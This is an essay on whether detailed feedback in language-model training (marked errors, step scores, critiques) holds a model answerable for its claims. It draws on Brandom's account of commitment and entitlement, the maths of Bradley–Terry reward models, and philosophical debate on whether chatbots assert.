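# Whether fine-grained, step-by-step and written feedback holds language models responsible for what they claim

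## Commitment, entitlement and training on human judgements

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. In this second stage, they rely heavily on judgements of its answers by people or other models. The most common judgement is a comparison, in which someone reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A judge can also give more detailed feedback by marking the sentence that is false, scoring each step of a piece of reasoning, or writing out what is wrong.

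People often give each other detailed feedback, and it usually does more than improve the other person's next sentence. Someone who says to a colleague "that figure is wrong, where did you get it?" treats the colleague as having made a claim and owing a source or a retraction. Philosophers of language have studied this relation between speakers and their claims closely. The question here is whether detailed feedback puts a language model in the same relation to its claims, or at least comes closer to doing so than a bare comparison of outputs does.

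### What a speaker takes on by making a claim

The philosophical account comes from Robert Brandom, who developed it at length in his 1994 book *Making It Explicit*. Brandom (2019) argues in *Asserting*, an essay first published in 1983, that people who claim something both give others a licence to use the claim as a premise and take on a responsibility to justify it if asked.

Suppose Ana tells Ben that the last train to Leeds leaves at 23:10. By saying so, she commits herself to the claim and to everything that follows from it, whether or not she has thought of it. She is committed, for example, to there being no train at 23:40, and to anyone who reaches the station at midnight needing another way home. Ben may now rely on what she said. He can tell Carla about the 23:10, and if Carla asks how he knows, he can say that Ana told him. On Brandom's account, this passes the job of justifying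 the claim back to Ana.

Entitlement is Ana's standing to make the claim. It rests on reasons, and other people can challenge it. She does not have to prove the claim in advance, because listeners treat a speaker as entitled to an assertion until someone raises a specific doubt. Carla might ask whether Ana, on a Sunday, used the weekday timetable. Ana can answer that she looked up the Sunday one. Her answer is a further claim, which Carla can also question, and Brandom sets no fixed point at which the questions must stop. But someone who reports what is in front of them in good light does not owe a defence to a person with no particular reason for doubt. If Ana cannot answer Carla's doubt, her claim loses its authority. Ben can then no longer refer questions to her, and if he keeps repeating the time, he has to defend it himself.

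Ana can also lose entitlement by contradicting herself. Suppose she later advises Ben to take the 23:40 home. She is now committed to two claims that cannot both be true. In Brandom's scheme, two claims are incompatible when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other, so Ana is entitled to neither until she gives one up. Until then she remains committed to both, which makes her responsible for resolving the contradiction.

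Brandom calls keeping track of all this scorekeeping. *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (Brandom, 2018) describes understanding an utterance as knowing what the speaker has become committed to, what would entitle the speaker to it, and what is incompatible with it. Every listener keeps a separate score. A listener who attributes a commitment treats the speaker as bound to a claim but does not have to agree with it. Carla can be certain that Ana is wrong about the train and still count her as committed to the 23:10. In fact she has to, because otherwise they would have nothing to disagree about.

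A sanction is a response that treats a performance as wrong. It may be a penalty, as when Ben makes Ana pay for his taxi, or a loss of standing, as when nobody asks Ana about trains again. Answerability means being open to demands to justify, correct or withdraw what one said. Sanctions and answerability often occur together, but not always. A baker who sells stale bread loses customers, which is a sanction of a sort, but he has made no claim that anyone is asking him to defend.

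Brandom also separates whether a speaker was entitled to make an assertion from whether the assertion is true. If Ana carefully read a misprinted timetable, she was entitled to her claim even though it was false. If she guessed and happened to be right, her claim was true but she wasn't entitled to it. Labelling a language model's answer "false" is therefore a different criticism from labelling it "nothing supports this", and an answer can deserve either one alone.

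Brandom presents commitment and entitlement as analogues of obligation and permission. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that the analogy cannot be right and that it is doubtful whether commitment is a normative notion at all. The analogy does look strained, because people are normally permitted to do what they are obliged to do, but whenever they speak carelessly they are committed to things they are not entitled to. Brandom himself allows for "bare assertions", where a speaker insists on a claim while admitting that no justification is possible, though he treats them as a special case that makes sense only among people who usually justify what they say. Neither difficulty much affects the use of these terms here, because Ana, Ben and Carla can keep track of who has claimed what, and who has backed it up, without settling what kind of norm is involved. It is harder to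 settle whether a language model can make commitments as Ana does, and Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, denies that models undertake commitments at all.

### How training on human judgements works

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which he was still revising in November 2026, treats the recipe OpenAI used in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as canonical. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes that recipe in enough detail to follow a single judgement from the person who makes it to the model it changes.

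The researchers began with GPT-3, which could continue text but did not reliably answer questions, and trained it to imitate answers that people had written. Generation involves chance, so the same model can produce different answers to the same prompt. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine of these answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. About 40 contractors worked on the project, and the ranking data covered roughly 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

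To make these choices usable by a training algorithm, the team took a language model, replaced its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and trained the model to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher number than the rejected one. The resulting reward model can score answers that no person has read.

The last component is the policy, the language model being trained. It receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model returns one number for the answer, and the episode ends. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that answers with high scores become more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from, because the reward model is reliable only on text resembling its training data, and a policy that moves far enough from that model will produce nonsense that scores well. The roughly 31,000 prompts for this stage had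 no human labels, so the policy is trained on an estimate of what contractors would prefer rather than on their actual judgements.

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, RLHF is better thought of as a continuing process, because production teams keep updating the preference data and the reward models. Lambert describes it as one part of a longer sequence that now includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from checking whether an answer is correct, as is possible for many mathematics problems. *Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2023 paper, offers a shortcut that skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly from the pairs of answers, raising the probability of each preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one.

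### What a comparison leaves undetermined

The usual way to train the reward model is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the prompt, $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ for the function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The model sets the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another at $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores. Training then minimises, averaged over all the pairs,

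$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the difference is 1, the predicted probability of the judge's choice is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the difference grows to 3, the loss falls to about 0.05, so training pushes the two scores apart.

Now add the same constant $c$ to both scores:

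$$\big(r(x,y_{\text{preferred}}) + c\big) - \big(r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}) + c\big) = r(x,y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})$$

Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the loss, so scores of 2 and 1 fit the judge's choice exactly as well as scores of −7 and −8. Suppose a user asks when the last train leaves. One answer gives 23:10, the other gives 23:40, and the truth is 22:50. A judge might prefer the first answer, perhaps because it would strand the user for less time. That choice produces the same kind of record as a choice between two correct answers on grounds of tone, so the record is no evidence that either answer is acceptable.

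The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states this as a proposition and concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". Collecting more comparisons does not determine the constant. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated reward converges to the true one only up to an additive constant.

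One might hope that the later stages of training put the missing information back. They do not, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows. Under the RLHF objective with its penalty for straying, the best possible policy gives answer $y$ the probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is the sum of the remaining terms over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Add a constant to every score for this prompt. Each term grows by the same factor, $Z(x)$ grows by that factor as well, and the two cancel. The ideal policy comes out the same whether the scores put every available answer far above zero or far below it.

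Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the answers written by their contractors averaged 0. The shift is the same for every prompt, so it changes no ranking and, by the argument just given, leaves the ideal policy unchanged. A score below zero therefore doesn't mean that an answer isn't good enough.

Still, if judges regularly prefer true answers to false ones, the reward model will learn whatever features of the text go with truth, and the policy will produce more of them. How often judges prefer true answers depends partly on their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness when they labelled the training data, and reversed the order for the final evaluation. A network that scores thousands of prompts with the same parameters might also end up with something like an absolute scale, though the loss does not favour one.

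The InstructGPT project shows how much of a human judgement can be lost before it reaches the model. Before ranking the answers, contractors rated each one from 1 to 7 and answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it contained hallucination, meaning made-up information. These are absolute judgements, and the hallucination flag comes close to an accusation, but the loss for the reward model used only the rankings. The interface also encouraged contractors to mark answers of similar quality as tied, and the team then dropped the ties, so a contractor who found two answers equally and badly wrong contributed nothing through that pair. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes a similar limitation of pairwise data in general, which doesn't record whether the preferred answer was slightly better or much better. In what follows, a scalar comparison is a judgement only that one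 whole answer is better than another, which training turns into a single number.

### Richer feedback, and the question it raises

Three other formats record more of what a judge thinks. Fine-grained feedback labels parts of an answer, such as a false sentence or an irrelevant passage. Process supervision scores each step of the model's written reasoning, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect, whereas outcome supervision scores only the final answer. A critique explains in writing what is wrong with an answer and often why, and learning from language feedback uses such critiques, not only scores, to train the policy.

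The invariance described above does not hold for labels such as "correct" and "incorrect". In the loss Lambert gives for a model that scores reasoning steps, each step has its own label, which the model has to predict without a rival answer to compare. Suppose a step has a raw score of 1, which $\sigma$ turns into a 0.73 probability of being correct. If the label is "incorrect", the loss is about 1.3. Adding 3 to the score raises the loss to about 4. A score of zero now means even odds that the step is correct.

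Whole-answer labels also give absolute verdicts, however, so this property does not depend on fine-grained feedback. A model can be trained to predict whether final answers are correct without anyone telling it where a bad solution went wrong. Marking an answer wrong and locating the error are separate improvements on comparing answers, and a training method can include the first without the second. Even both together may not be enough for a judgement to hold a speaker to a claim.

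Whether any of this feedback treats the model as having committed itself to something, in a way that the comparison does not, depends partly on what the judge expresses. A judge who writes "the last train on Sundays is at 22:50, and this answer used the weekday timetable" attributes a particular claim to the model, rejects it, and gives a reason. Someone who clicks on the better of two answers may have thought the same thing but has not expressed it.

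Feedback can lose detail before it reaches the model in training. Developers can give the policy a critique as text, or they can reduce the critique to a score, which may tell the policy no more than a comparison could have. The InstructGPT project did not use its hallucination flags in training, even as a score.

After training, a user who doubts the 23:10 might ask the model for its source. The model might defend the time with the right timetable or withdraw it. If it withdraws the time, it may or may not also withdraw the advice to leave the restaurant at half past ten, which followed from it. Responding well would not by itself show what kind of feedback the model was trained on, because if judges preferred answers that admit mistakes, a model could learn to admit them from scalar comparisons alone.

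## What a judgement must contain to hold a speaker to a claim

Brandom's account of how people talk to one another implies a checklist for grading answers, though he did not write one. If making a claim commits the speaker to it and its consequences, and obliges the speaker to give reasons, then a judge who holds the speaker to the claim has to address all three. The judgement should identify a particular claim, assess whether it is correct rather than whether the judge likes it, and distinguish a false claim from an unsupported one. It should also give a reason, trace what the claim implies and what it rules out, and leave room for the speaker to defend or withdraw it.

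### What each condition asks of a judge

Kibble (2020), in *From Discursive Practice to Logic?*, explains that in Brandom's scheme the smallest thing a speaker can take responsibility for is a proposition, roughly what a whole declarative sentence expresses. Ana can defend "the last train to Leeds leaves at 23:10" but not "23:10" on its own. A page of travel advice is too large to judge as a whole, because she may have made a dozen claims in it and got one wrong.

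One way to tell a standard of correctness from a standard of liking is to ask what would count against the judgement. A timetable could show that Carla is mistaken if she thinks the time in Ana's message is wrong, but not if she prefers the message because it is short.

"Correct" can mean either justified or true. If a misprinted timetable misled Ana, she would be entitled to her claim even though it was false. Brandom distinguishes the two senses by what a listener is prepared to do. A listener who takes a claim as justified lets other people rely on the speaker for it, while one who takes it as true is ready to assert it themselves. A judge whose only label is "wrong" can't show whether they are denying that the claim is justified or that it is true.

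"Unsupported" also covers several faults. In one of Laurier's examples, a match is dry, which is a reason to expect it to light, but also very cold, which is a reason to expect it not to. Someone who predicts a flame has some support, but perhaps not enough. A speaker can also have decent evidence and claim more than it warrants. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, contrasts "Some studies suggest that sleep deprivation may impair" one kind of memory with a version that begins "Without question" and extends the harm to every area of thought. Bakhshi treats the second as a fault of entitlement, because readers will reason from a claim that is stronger than the evidence for it.

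A judge who can choose only between "true" and "false" has no label for such cases. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, proposes three statuses for what AI systems say in high-stakes matters: licensed assertion, licensed denial and "Undetermined". These are not truth values; they describe whether the available grounds justify a verdict by the system. The scheme covers answers, not feedback on answers, but people who label answers need something like "Undetermined" just as much.

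It is less clear whether a judge must also give a reason. Kibble notes that players in the simplest version of Brandom's game cannot ask for reasons. They can challenge a claim only by asserting something incompatible with it, so "no, it leaves at 22:50" is already a challenge, even without an explanation. (Brandom later conceded that the game needs a separate move for challenges.)

A reason adds some indication of what would settle the dispute. Jülich imagines a citizen asking a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. The citizen might accept a committee's finding that payments bought favourable lease terms, and still ask why corruption counts as serious only above $500,000. A person who merely marked the chatbot's verdict as wrong could be disputing either the payments or the threshold, and each would need a different reply.

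The demand to follow consequences and incompatibilities comes from scorekeeping. *Pragmatism and Inferentialism* (MacFarlane, 2009) illustrates scorekeeping with two players, Jill and Tom. Jill lists the claims Tom is committed to and stars the ones he is entitled to. When Tom asserts that boysenberries are red, Jill writes that down. She also writes "boysenberries are coloured", which Tom never mentioned, because she thinks anything red is coloured. If she takes the berries' redness as good evidence that they are edible, and has starred "boysenberries are red", she also stars "boysenberries are edible", unless something else on Tom's list rules it out. She then notices that Tom has also claimed boysenberries are blue, so she removes the star from "red" and leaves "blue" without one. If Tom withdraws a claim, she deletes it and the entries that depended on it, which may restore his entitlement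 to another claim.

Laurier objects to the rule under which Tom lost both stars. Brandom explicitly allows that someone can contradict themselves and still be entitled to one of the claims, which would be impossible if merely holding two incompatible commitments removed entitlement to both. Laurier therefore reads incompatibility as a relation between entitlements, in which full entitlement to one claim excludes full entitlement to the other. Suppose a model gives the last train as 22:50 in its first sentence, citing the right timetable, and as 23:40 in its fourth, citing nothing. On MacFarlane's version of the rule, a judge should mark both sentences as lacking entitlement until the model drops one, whereas on Laurier's the judge could mark only the fourth, which seems closer to what a sensible editor would do.

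Finally, the speaker has to be able to respond. Shapiro (2018) writes in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion* that a speaker may meet an appropriate challenge by citing something in support of the claim, neutralising the challenge, or retracting the claim. Ana can produce the Sunday timetable, show that Carla was looking at trains to Leicester, or take the claim back. She remains committed to the claim until she retracts it.

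This last condition depends on preferring Brandom's account of assertion to an older one. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce held that to assert something is to accept a penalty, usually some loss of reputation, if it turns out untrue. On that view, a judge would need to do little more than penalise a false claim, and a good deal of model training would qualify. Shapiro argues that this kind of liability leaves out the duty to justify a claim. A detective who declares "I'll eat my hat if it turns out Smith isn't guilty" must answer an apparent proof of Smith's innocence or accept the penalty. But if someone simply asks for evidence of Smith's guilt, it is not clear that the detective owes any, and "Just wait and you'll see" may be a fair reply. It would not be enough from someone who had asserted that Smith is guilty. Brandom also distinguishes liability to punishment from the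 duty to justify, and presumes that the liability is the more primitive of the two.

People regularly hold one another to claims without meeting the whole list of requirements. "No, it doesn't" is often enough in conversation, because the speaker can ask "why not?" and the other person can explain. A judgement collected for training usually isn't part of a conversation, so anything the judge leaves out is not filled in later.

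### How the usual formats do

The table compares five formats against the conditions. It shows only what each format lets a competent and conscientious judge record. "Thumbs up or down" means a verdict on one whole answer, without a second answer to compare.

| Condition | Comparison | Thumbs up or down | Marked error | Step score | Critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks out a particular claim | Only if the answers differ in one claim | Only if the answer makes one claim | Yes, if the mark covers one claim | Often, though a step may contain several claims | Yes, if the writer names the claim |
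| Correctness, not liking | Depends on the instructions | Depends on the instructions | Yes, for labels such as "false" | Yes | Depends on the writer |
| False versus unsupported | No | No | Only with separate labels | Not with a single "incorrect" label | Possible |
| Gives a reason | No | No | At most the type of error | No | Possible |
| Consequences and incompatibilities | No | No | Only by marking each affected sentence | Partly, since later steps have their own scores | Possible |
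| Defence or withdrawal | Nothing definite to answer | Nothing definite to answer | A claim to defend, but no stated objection | A step to defend, but no stated objection | An objection to answer, if it reaches the speaker |

Many entries in the critique column are "possible" because the writer of a critique can meet those conditions but doesn't have to. For example, the critique "This reads a bit clumsily" meets none of the conditions.

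A comparison can be designed to be quite specific. If two answers are identical except that one gives the time of a train as 22:50 and the other as 23:10, a preference between them must concern the time. But the Bradley–Terry loss would not indicate whether the preferred time was right.

Step scores fit Brandom's scheme awkwardly. A judge who scores a step often wants to know if it follows from the steps before it. MacFarlane argues that the game in *Making It Explicit* has no sanction for a bad inference as such. Players are sanctioned for being committed to a claim without being entitled to it, however they reached it. If someone challenges Tom's claim that an apple is ripe, he can defend it by saying that it's a red Winesap, even if he didn't reach the claim that way and sees no connection between the two. A strict step scorer would fault Tom's reasoning, but Jill would leave his star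 in place. So a step score can be more demanding than scorekeeping about how the speaker reached a claim, while recording less about what the claim commits the speaker to.

### Two answers with four claims each

A small calculation shows how much the formats differ in what they record. Two answers make four claims each, and every claim is either true or false, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible patterns. Suppose all the patterns are equally likely at first, and a rater prefers the answer with more true claims. The rater picks the first answer.

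The two answers have the same number of true claims in

$$\binom{4}{0}^2+\binom{4}{1}^2+\binom{4}{2}^2+\binom{4}{3}^2+\binom{4}{4}^2 = 1+16+36+16+1 = 70$$

patterns. The other 186 divide evenly between the answers, so a strict preference for the first leaves 93. In bits, where one bit is the information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities, the preference supplies $\log_2(256/93)$, or about 1.5. If the interface forces a choice even when the answers tie, the 70 ties stay possible as well, and 163 patterns remain.

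Eight correct marks, one for each claim, leave only one possible pattern and so supply 8 bits. Real raters make mistakes, and if each mark had an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong, the eight together would supply about 4.2 bits on average. Mistakes would weaken the comparison too.

None of the eight claims has the same truth value in all 93 remaining patterns. The preferred answer contains at least one false claim in 78 of them, and in 4 patterns, three of its four claims are false. Any given claim in the preferred answer is true in 64 of the 93, so the preference raises its probability from 50% to about 69%. A reward model could learn a good deal from such evidence over many thousands of comparisons, but one preference does not establish whether a given claim is true.

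The reasoning so far assumes that the rater only counts true claims, but style may matter too. If a rater might choose the better-written answer even when all its claims are false and all the other answer's claims are true, then the choice rules out none of the 256 patterns. It may still make some of them less likely, but how much less depends on how the rater weighs style against truth, which the choice doesn't show.

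A thumbs up can give more information than a comparison. Suppose a rater gives a thumbs up only when all four claims in an answer are true. A thumbs up then leaves only one of the 16 possible combinations of true and false claims, but a thumbs down leaves the other 15, so it is almost no help in finding which claims are false.

The calculation also treats the claims as unconnected, but claims seldom are. Suppose the first answer states that the last train leaves at 23:10 and then that some train leaves after 23:00. If the first claim is true, so is the second, which rules out a quarter of the patterns and leaves 192. Eight correct marks now supply slightly less than 8 bits, because anyone who knows that the first claim is true can work out the second without seeing its mark. Eight separate labels don't record that connection, so a learner has to find it another way.

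### From a specific label to an attributed commitment

Feedback can be very specific without treating the model as having committed itself to anything. An inspector in a pottery who circles a crack in a plate has located the fault exactly and applied a standard that doesn't depend on her tastes. She may even write down a reason, such as that the kiln was too hot, but she does not think the plate has claimed anything. The items on the list that apply only to claims are whether a claim is false or merely unsupported, what follows from it, and whether its author can defend it or take it back.

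Conversely, a judgement can hold a speaker answerable for all their claims without singling one out, as in "I don't believe a word of this, where did you get it?"

Brandom's definition of attributing a commitment is surprisingly demanding. To attribute a claim to Ana, Carla must be disposed to accept it as proper when other people refer questions about the claim to Ana. She meets this condition if she treats Ben's "Ana told me" as a legitimate answer, whether or not she agrees with Ana about the time.

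Suppose a contractor checks a model's sentence against a timetable, marks it "false" and moves on. On Brandom's definition, she attributes a commitment to the model only if she thinks it proper to send a doubtful traveller back to the model for its reasons. She may never have considered this, or she may think people should ask the railway. In either case, her mark corrects a text but does not attribute a commitment. This is true whether or not a language model is a fit target for such referrals, which is a separate question.

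A related objection is that a marker can label faults reliably without understanding the claims it marks. Brandom's standard example is a parrot trained to produce "It's getting warmer" whenever the temperature passes 80 degrees. However reliable the parrot is, it asserts nothing, because it can't tell reasons for the remark from reasons against it, or what the remark permits from what it rules out. The same test applies to whoever does the marking. Software that compares sentences with a database might flag the 23:10 more reliably than any person. But if it only matches times, it can't take account of a notice that the timetable changed last week, or recognise that the advice about when to leave the restaurant is now in doubt too. A good human marker could do both, though the two marks might be identical in the data.

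So the objection holds against the label alone, but much less against the person who applied it. Brandom adds that the responses of a thermostat or a parrot mean nothing to it, though they can mean something to us. An editor who sees the software's flag may use it as grounds for challenging the sentence, and the flag then becomes part of the editor's scorekeeping. Jülich argues, about machine-made claims, that reliability alone does not provide grounds that anyone can examine and contest. His argument extends easily to machine-made criticism of those claims.

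Someone who takes Brandom's holism seriously will go further and ask why one mark on one sentence should count as scorekeeping at all. For Brandom, a claim gets its meaning from its connections with other claims, and a person who judges has a continuing responsibility to draw consequences, find reasons and reject whatever is incompatible, so that the judgements form a unified whole. Marking one sentence does none of this.

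Brandom asks scorekeepers for only a threshold mastery of how claims bear on one another. If they had to trace every consequence of a claim, nobody would ever have kept score. A marker who passes the threshold can make one entry in a score and leave the rest implicit, as people do when they answer "that's wrong" and expect the listener to see which other claims must be given up. The holist's objection therefore fails against such a marker. It still counts against treating the recorded mark as the whole score, because whatever the marker left implicit has to come from somewhere else.

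The same distinction also works in favour of simple comparisons. A rater told to choose the more accurate answer may read both closely, notice the weekday timetable, and judge that it is wrong, along with the advice that depends on it, before clicking. That rater has kept score about as well as Jill does. Anyone who knows the instruction can take the click as a judgement that one answer is more accurate than the other, but can't tell from it which claim decided the matter. The recorded format is therefore poor evidence of what a judge had in mind, since a rater may attribute errors carefully before making a comparison, or label a sentence by reflex.

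It also matters whether the judge addresses the speaker. Brandom describes scorekeeping as a relation between an "I" and a "Thou", and his talk of challenging and deferring suggests two people speaking to each other. But *Brandom's Challenges* observes that he uses the "I" and "Thou" phrase mainly to reject accounts that explain language through a speaker's relation to the whole community. A juror can keep careful score on a witness without speaking to her. People who mark errors for a training set are often in the same position, writing for a developer or a file. They can attribute commitments to the speaker, but someone has to put the objection to the speaker to give it a chance to defend or withdraw the claim.

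### Laurier's doubts about commitment itself

All of this relies on commitment, which Laurier thinks nobody has explained well enough. Brandom presents commitment as normative, a matter of what is appropriate or required, but Laurier asks where the norm is. If someone is committed to killing a neighbour because he said he would, it seems wrong to conclude that he has a reason to do it, at least in the sense in which people have reasons for what they are entitled to do.

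The same puzzle arises for claims. On Brandom's account, someone committed to the sky's being red is thereby committed to its not being blue. Laurier points out that this person can't fail to have the second commitment, and since it is impossible to go wrong, he sees no norm connecting the two. But the person can refuse to acknowledge the second commitment, and that would be irrational. Laurier therefore tentatively suggests that the norms concern acknowledgements, the acts by which people accept what they are committed to. He describes his aim as clarification rather than criticism.

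With this change, the list needs one adjustment. The judge would hold that a speaker who gave 23:10 ought to acknowledge, when it comes up, that there is a train after 23:00, instead of recording that the speaker is also committed to it. This may be an improvement in practice, because acknowledgement is visible and a judge can check for it by asking. If a speaker has not acknowledged the original commitment, perhaps because it is a remote consequence of other things they said, Laurier finds it unclear whether rationality requires them to acknowledge what follows from it. A judge who takes that doubt seriously should first get the speaker to accept 23:10 as their claim, and only then fault them for missing what it implies.

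## Arguments over whether training can hold a model responsible

Several philosophers think that correcting a language model cannot hold it responsible, because a model cannot owe anyone a reply. On their view, this is true even when a judge picks out a claim, explains what is wrong with it and waits for a reply. They disagree about what the model lacks, which matters because richer feedback could help with some of the missing things but not others.

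### Whether a speaker needs something to lose

*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two requirements for assertion. The speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that their purpose is to be true or informative. The agents it talks with must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms. A language model that has completed only its first stage of training fails the first requirement, because that stage selects only for likely continuations. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns such a model into a chatbot, may enable it to meet this requirement if the training aims at correctness.

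*Are language models rational?* (2024) applies a similar idea to a model's internal states. If fine-tuning selects those states because they contribute to truthfulness, truth becomes part of the standard by which they count as correct, and RLHF is one way to make that selection. How well it works presumably depends on what the judges reward. The InstructGPT contractors put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness when they labelled the training data, so their choices arguably selected for useful answers that were often also true. Marking a particular sentence "false" selects for truth much more clearly, so fine-grained feedback has an advantage over comparisons on the first requirement.

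Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain that Butlin and Viebahn set three conditions for sanctioning a speaker: listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People do keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and RLHF may satisfy the second condition, because human assessments shape what the model is disposed to say. But Butlin and Viebahn think the third condition fails, because a chatbot has no interests and so nothing can be bad for it. To have interests, it would probably need to be conscious, or to care about something in itself or its surroundings.

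They defend the third condition with the example of a thermometer that has a feedback button. Users press the button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. The thermometer meets the first two conditions, but it seems implausible that it asserts the temperature or that users sanction it by pressing the button.

For Butlin and Viebahn, then, fine-tuning is a more elaborate version of the thermometer's button. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, quotes their verdict on two chatbots, one of them DeepMind's Sparrow: people can mark its answers down and feed the marks back, but "there is no sense in which this is bad for the systems". Sparrow's raters judged whether answers broke particular rules as well as which answers they preferred. If even those specific judgements were not sanctions, marking individual sentences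 won't produce sanctions either, just as separate buttons for "too high" and "too low" would make a thermometer a better instrument without making it any more of a speaker.

Schlangen's (2025) keynote talk, *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the idea of commitment: "If it cannot have consequences when broken, it's not a commitment." He says there is some accountability when people stop using a model that gives bad answers or its developer retrains it, "but only in aggregate". For example, a developer might retrain a model because it gave too many wrong train times, without anyone having to answer for a particular one, such as 23:10. Schlangen thinks only persons can bear the right kind of consequence, because they have reasons to care for themselves, whereas a developer can back up a chatbot and restore it.

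Williams and Bayne accept much of this but deny that it settles the matter. Chatbots switch between stating, asking and pretending, and they defend, explain and retract their statements, as people expect of each other. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day has fewer of these abilities. Losing credibility isn't bad for toddlers in any robust sense either, but carers still correct them ("that's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros"), and they learn. Williams and Bayne call toddlers "proto-asserters" because they have only some of the features of assertion, or have them only partly. They put chatbots in the same category, though with a different mix of features. The thermometer doesn't qualify because it can't defend a reading and has nothing like beliefs. They think the intuition that it isn't even a proto-asserter would weaken if an engineer added such abilities.

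The toddler example shows that correction can make sense before the speaker has a reputation to lose. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, since carers expect a child to grow into someone who minds being thought unreliable, and fine-tuning doesn't obviously lead a chatbot to mind this. There is also a dispute about whether assertion comes in degrees. Williams and Bayne quote Green and Michel, who say that asserting, promising and betting are "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". This does seem true of betting, since it is hard to imagine partly making a bet. Williams and Bayne reply that the capacities behind assertion develop piecemeal, which seems right about children, whatever we call the intermediate stage.

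Another reply to Butlin and Viebahn is that their third condition suits Peirce's account of assertion, on which a speaker accepts a penalty for being wrong, better than it suits Brandom's. Suppose a retired surveyor tells a neighbour where the boundary between their gardens runs. She no longer cares about her professional reputation, and he couldn't damage it anyway. If he asks how she knows, she still owes him a reason. Butlin and Viebahn could rightly answer that he could harm her other interests, but what she owes him doesn't seem to depend on how much harm he could do.

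### What kind of sanction a reward is

In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom distinguishes external from internal sanctions. He imagines a community where people may enter a certain hut only if they display the right kind of leaf. The others might beat anyone who enters without one. This sanction is external, because an observer can describe the beating without mentioning any norm. They might instead deny the offender the right to attend the weekly festival. This sanction is internal to the system of norms, because it changes what the offender is entitled to do. Ben applies an external sanction when he makes Ana pay for his taxi, and an internal one when he stops accepting "Ana told me" as a defence of anything.

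A reward is more like the beating, though it doesn't hurt. The score changes the policy's parameters, and so the probabilities of its future answers, and we can describe this process completely without mentioning entitlement. The score $r(x,y)$ also depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on the policy's record. People trust Ana less after her third wrong train time than after her first, but a fixed reward model gives the policy's thousandth false train time the same score as its first if the prompt and answer are the same.

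A low reward isn't even reliably a penalty. Suppose a policy has only two possible answers to a prompt and gives the first a probability of $p=\sigma(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is a number that training adjusts. If the answers earn rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the expected reward is $J = p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_2$, and its slope is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)(r_1 - r_2)$$

If a judge rewards each answer with its estimate of the probability that the answer is true, two answers that are probably false might get 0.2 and 0.1. If the policy starts at $p = 0.5$, the slope is $0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.025$, so training makes the first answer more likely even though it is probably false. If the judge is certain that both are false and gives each a zero, the slope is zero and the rewards don't change the policy on this prompt. Training would move the policy away from both answers only if it sometimes produced a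 third with a higher score, such as "I don't know".

Marked errors and step scores have an advantage over comparisons because a reward model trained on labels such as "incorrect" learns an absolute standard. But when reinforcement learning uses that model's scores as rewards, the policy still learns only which of its available answers did better, as it would from comparisons.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, take a more favourable view of RLHF. They argue that human preferences determine which sentences a model ought to produce in RLHF, much as norms shared among speakers determine what is correct in Brandom's framework. They therefore describe negative feedback as a form of "normative 'sanctioning'". They don't see it as a problem that this sanction is a physical change to the model's weights. Following work that builds on the legal philosopher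 H. L. A. Hart, they suggest that the same practice can look like a set of dispositions from outside and a set of norms from inside.

They are right that a physical description does not rule out a normative one. A judge's sentence, for example, is also a sequence of sounds. But the inside view has to belong to someone. The contractor who ranks the answers may well have it, though it is much less clear that the model being trained does.

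Their account also makes correctness depend too much on the feedback. If contractors prefer the answer that gives 23:10 for the last train, and the reward model learns to prefer it too, that answer is still wrong, because the train leaves at 22:50. Arai and Tsugawa themselves point out that consistently poor ratings for ethical answers would probably produce an unethical model. Brandom distinguishes what people do from what they ought to do, and this applies to sanctions too, since a community can wrongly beat someone who had the right leaf.

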